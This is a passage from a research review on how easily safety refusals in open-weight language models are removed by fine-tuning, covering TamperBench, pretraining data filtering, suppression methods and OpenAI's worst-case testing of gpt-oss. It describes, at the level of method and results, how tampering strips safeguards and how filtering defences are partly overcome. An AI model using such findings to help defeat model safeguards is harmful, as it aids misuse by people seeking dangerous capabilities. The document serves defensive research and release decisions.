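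These numbers are far below those in many papers that propose defences. Such papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find resistance to several hundred at best, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. The results are hard to compare because teams choose their own attacks and measures. TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues published in February 2026, gives researchers a common test.

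Researchers tampered with 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, ranging from fine-tuning on harmless data to training on harmful examples. For each combination of model and tampering method, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without reducing its general ability by more than a tenth. They graded the model's responses to harmful requests on how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were, then averaged the grades into a score from 0 to 1. The score is therefore not the share of requests with which the model complied.

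All 21 models exceeded 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had defended. The most resistant, made with a method called TAR, had a worst-case score 0.12 below that of the undefended model. But even before tampering, it scored only about 18% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, and few people would want to download a model that had lost so much. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

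Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences on three models. None withstood the full set of attacks, but some helped against a much weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned it. That would help when a user's data happens to contain a few bad examples. Against full-strength training, the tuned versions still had harmfulness scores of at least 0.82.

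In a smaller set of tests on larger models, training on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3 32B to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B to 0.93, slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families reached in the main tests. Safety behavior therefore seems no harder to overturn in larger open models.

### Removing knowledge instead of a disposition

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a view that refusal is a disposition, which safety fine-tuning often adds as a "wrapper" around intact abilities. If the model never acquired the dangerous knowledge, removing the wrapper exposes little, and someone who wants the model to have that knowledge has to train it in.

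Removing knowledge of a subject from the model changes the number of examples needed. Choosing between refusal and compliance takes one bit, but independent facts have to be taught one by one, as with learners that memorize. Suppose a subject consists of 10,000 facts that the model can't infer from what it already knows, and each document conveys ten of them. Teaching them all then takes at least 1,000 documents, whatever the training method. The number of examples now depends on how much the model has to learn, so a developer can raise it by removing more of the subject.

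In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to hazardous biology. They first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. In the stricter version they removed all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training, and the researchers kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training and did not visibly harm the models' other abilities.

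The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 documents about the missing subject. The models resisted this training for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid the defences applied after pretraining.

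Rosati and colleagues obtained a much less favorable result. In their hardest setting, one of the filtered models reached 60% on the biology test after about 126 steps. That is more steps than any of the nine other defences withstood, but far fewer than 10,000. The difference may come largely from the test. O'Brien and colleagues used selected questions because a model can score 46% on the full test by always choosing the longest answer. Rosati and colleagues apparently used the full test, on which the unfiltered model scored just over 50% after all its pretraining. The filtered model is unlikely to have learned more biology in 126 steps than the unfiltered model learned in pretraining, so some of its gain was probably skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

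O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a large amount, and their own runs took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They expect the data to be the harder part, since it comes from datasets and tests that cost their creators more than $200,000. But nobody knows how good the data has to be, so a cheaper collection might be enough.

### Better filters and active suppression

Removing whole documents from the training data discards a lot of harmless text and misses short dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering,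 the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The effect of token filtering grew with model size, but larger filtered models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining computation, to catch up with unfiltered models.

A filter also depends on correct labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. They train the model so that documents labeled as covering the unwanted subject change only a reserved set of weights, which they delete afterwards. Documents on the subject that the labeling missed also tend to change mostly those weights, so the deletion removes some of what the model learned from them too.

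Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter the training data and also regularly interrupt training with a step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they removed. The table shows how many fine-tuning tokens models needed to predict text on the missing subject as well as an unfiltered model does.

| Study | Parameters | Subject removed | Unlearning after pretraining | Filtering documents | New method |
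|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 13 million | 85–92 million | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.15 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression raised the amount of training data needed to overcome the defence about twentyfold over filtering alone, up from threefold in their smallest model. They trained each model only once, and suppression also somewhat reduced the models' knowledge of biology. The absolute amounts are tiny, since 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the model.

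Filtering looks nearly a thousand times weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's study than in the study by Shilov and colleagues. The models and data differ, but the choice of measure probably also contributes to the gap. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on educational web pages and measured how well the models predicted medical papers. A filtered model could improve at this partly by learning how such papers are written, without learning much medicine. The number of tokens needed for relearning is therefore meaningful only alongside a test of the ability that matters. On medical questions, the suppressed models still scored lower than the filtered ones at the end of longer fine-tuning runs.

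### What filtering leaves exposed

A model can use information it never learned if a user puts it in the prompt. Filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of such material prevented this, but none of the combinations they tested held up when they both supplied the passage and fine-tuned the model. They point out that a person who can already find the right passage may gain little from the model's help.

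Filtering also seems unsuited to protecting the refusals themselves. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering toxic and generally harmful text out of the training data did not consistently make models harder to fine-tune for harm. They speculate that toxicity and willingness to comply require no precise knowledge, so a model can learn them from almost anywhere. Knowledge of a scientific method, however, comes from a small share of the documents. A developer who filters well should therefore still expect fine-tuning to remove the refusals, but the resulting model will know less about the filtered subjects.

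Removing a subject from a model's training data needn't make it harder to teach the model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. Models that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as models trained on unfiltered data, with no notable rise in needless refusals. Models trained on data filtered by document did worse, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

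### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

A developer that can't keep refusals in place can estimate how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an opponent with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this opponent, they reduced refusals to nearly zero while keeping the model's abilities, and trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

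The comparison model was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and on average did about as well as o3 on tests by SecureBio, an outside organization. In hacking, it scored no better than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

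Wallace and colleagues also compared the modified gpt-oss with existing open models. It was generally the most capable in biology, though by small margins on several tests. The researchers had not given the other models the same training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

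OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and cut several related datasets by about half. This had little visible effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut. The result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a fact from half of the documents that contain it.

Such a test gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because someone else may find better data or a better method. Wallace and colleagues name further pretraining on the removed documents as one possibility. They also warn against looking only at marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. Several releases could each add little risk but together take open models past a dangerous level.

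The same problem came up in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training before publishing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%.

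The reduction may also be easy to reverse. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot may have withheld practice in using knowledge the base already had, and the experiments on filtered pretraining provide little evidence about how long the reduction would last. Hacking is also harder to filter out than a specialized branch of biology because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

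A developer deciding whether to publish weights should assume that refusals offer almost no protection against a determined opponent. Refusals are still worth training because they reduce casual misuse, but the decision should depend on what the model can do without them. If those capabilities are unacceptable, the developer can remove the relevant knowledge during pretraining and repeat the worst-case test, or keep the weights private. The developer also needs a safety margin for attack methods that nobody has found yet, because it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas a company that runs a fine-tuning service can change its defences after each new attack.
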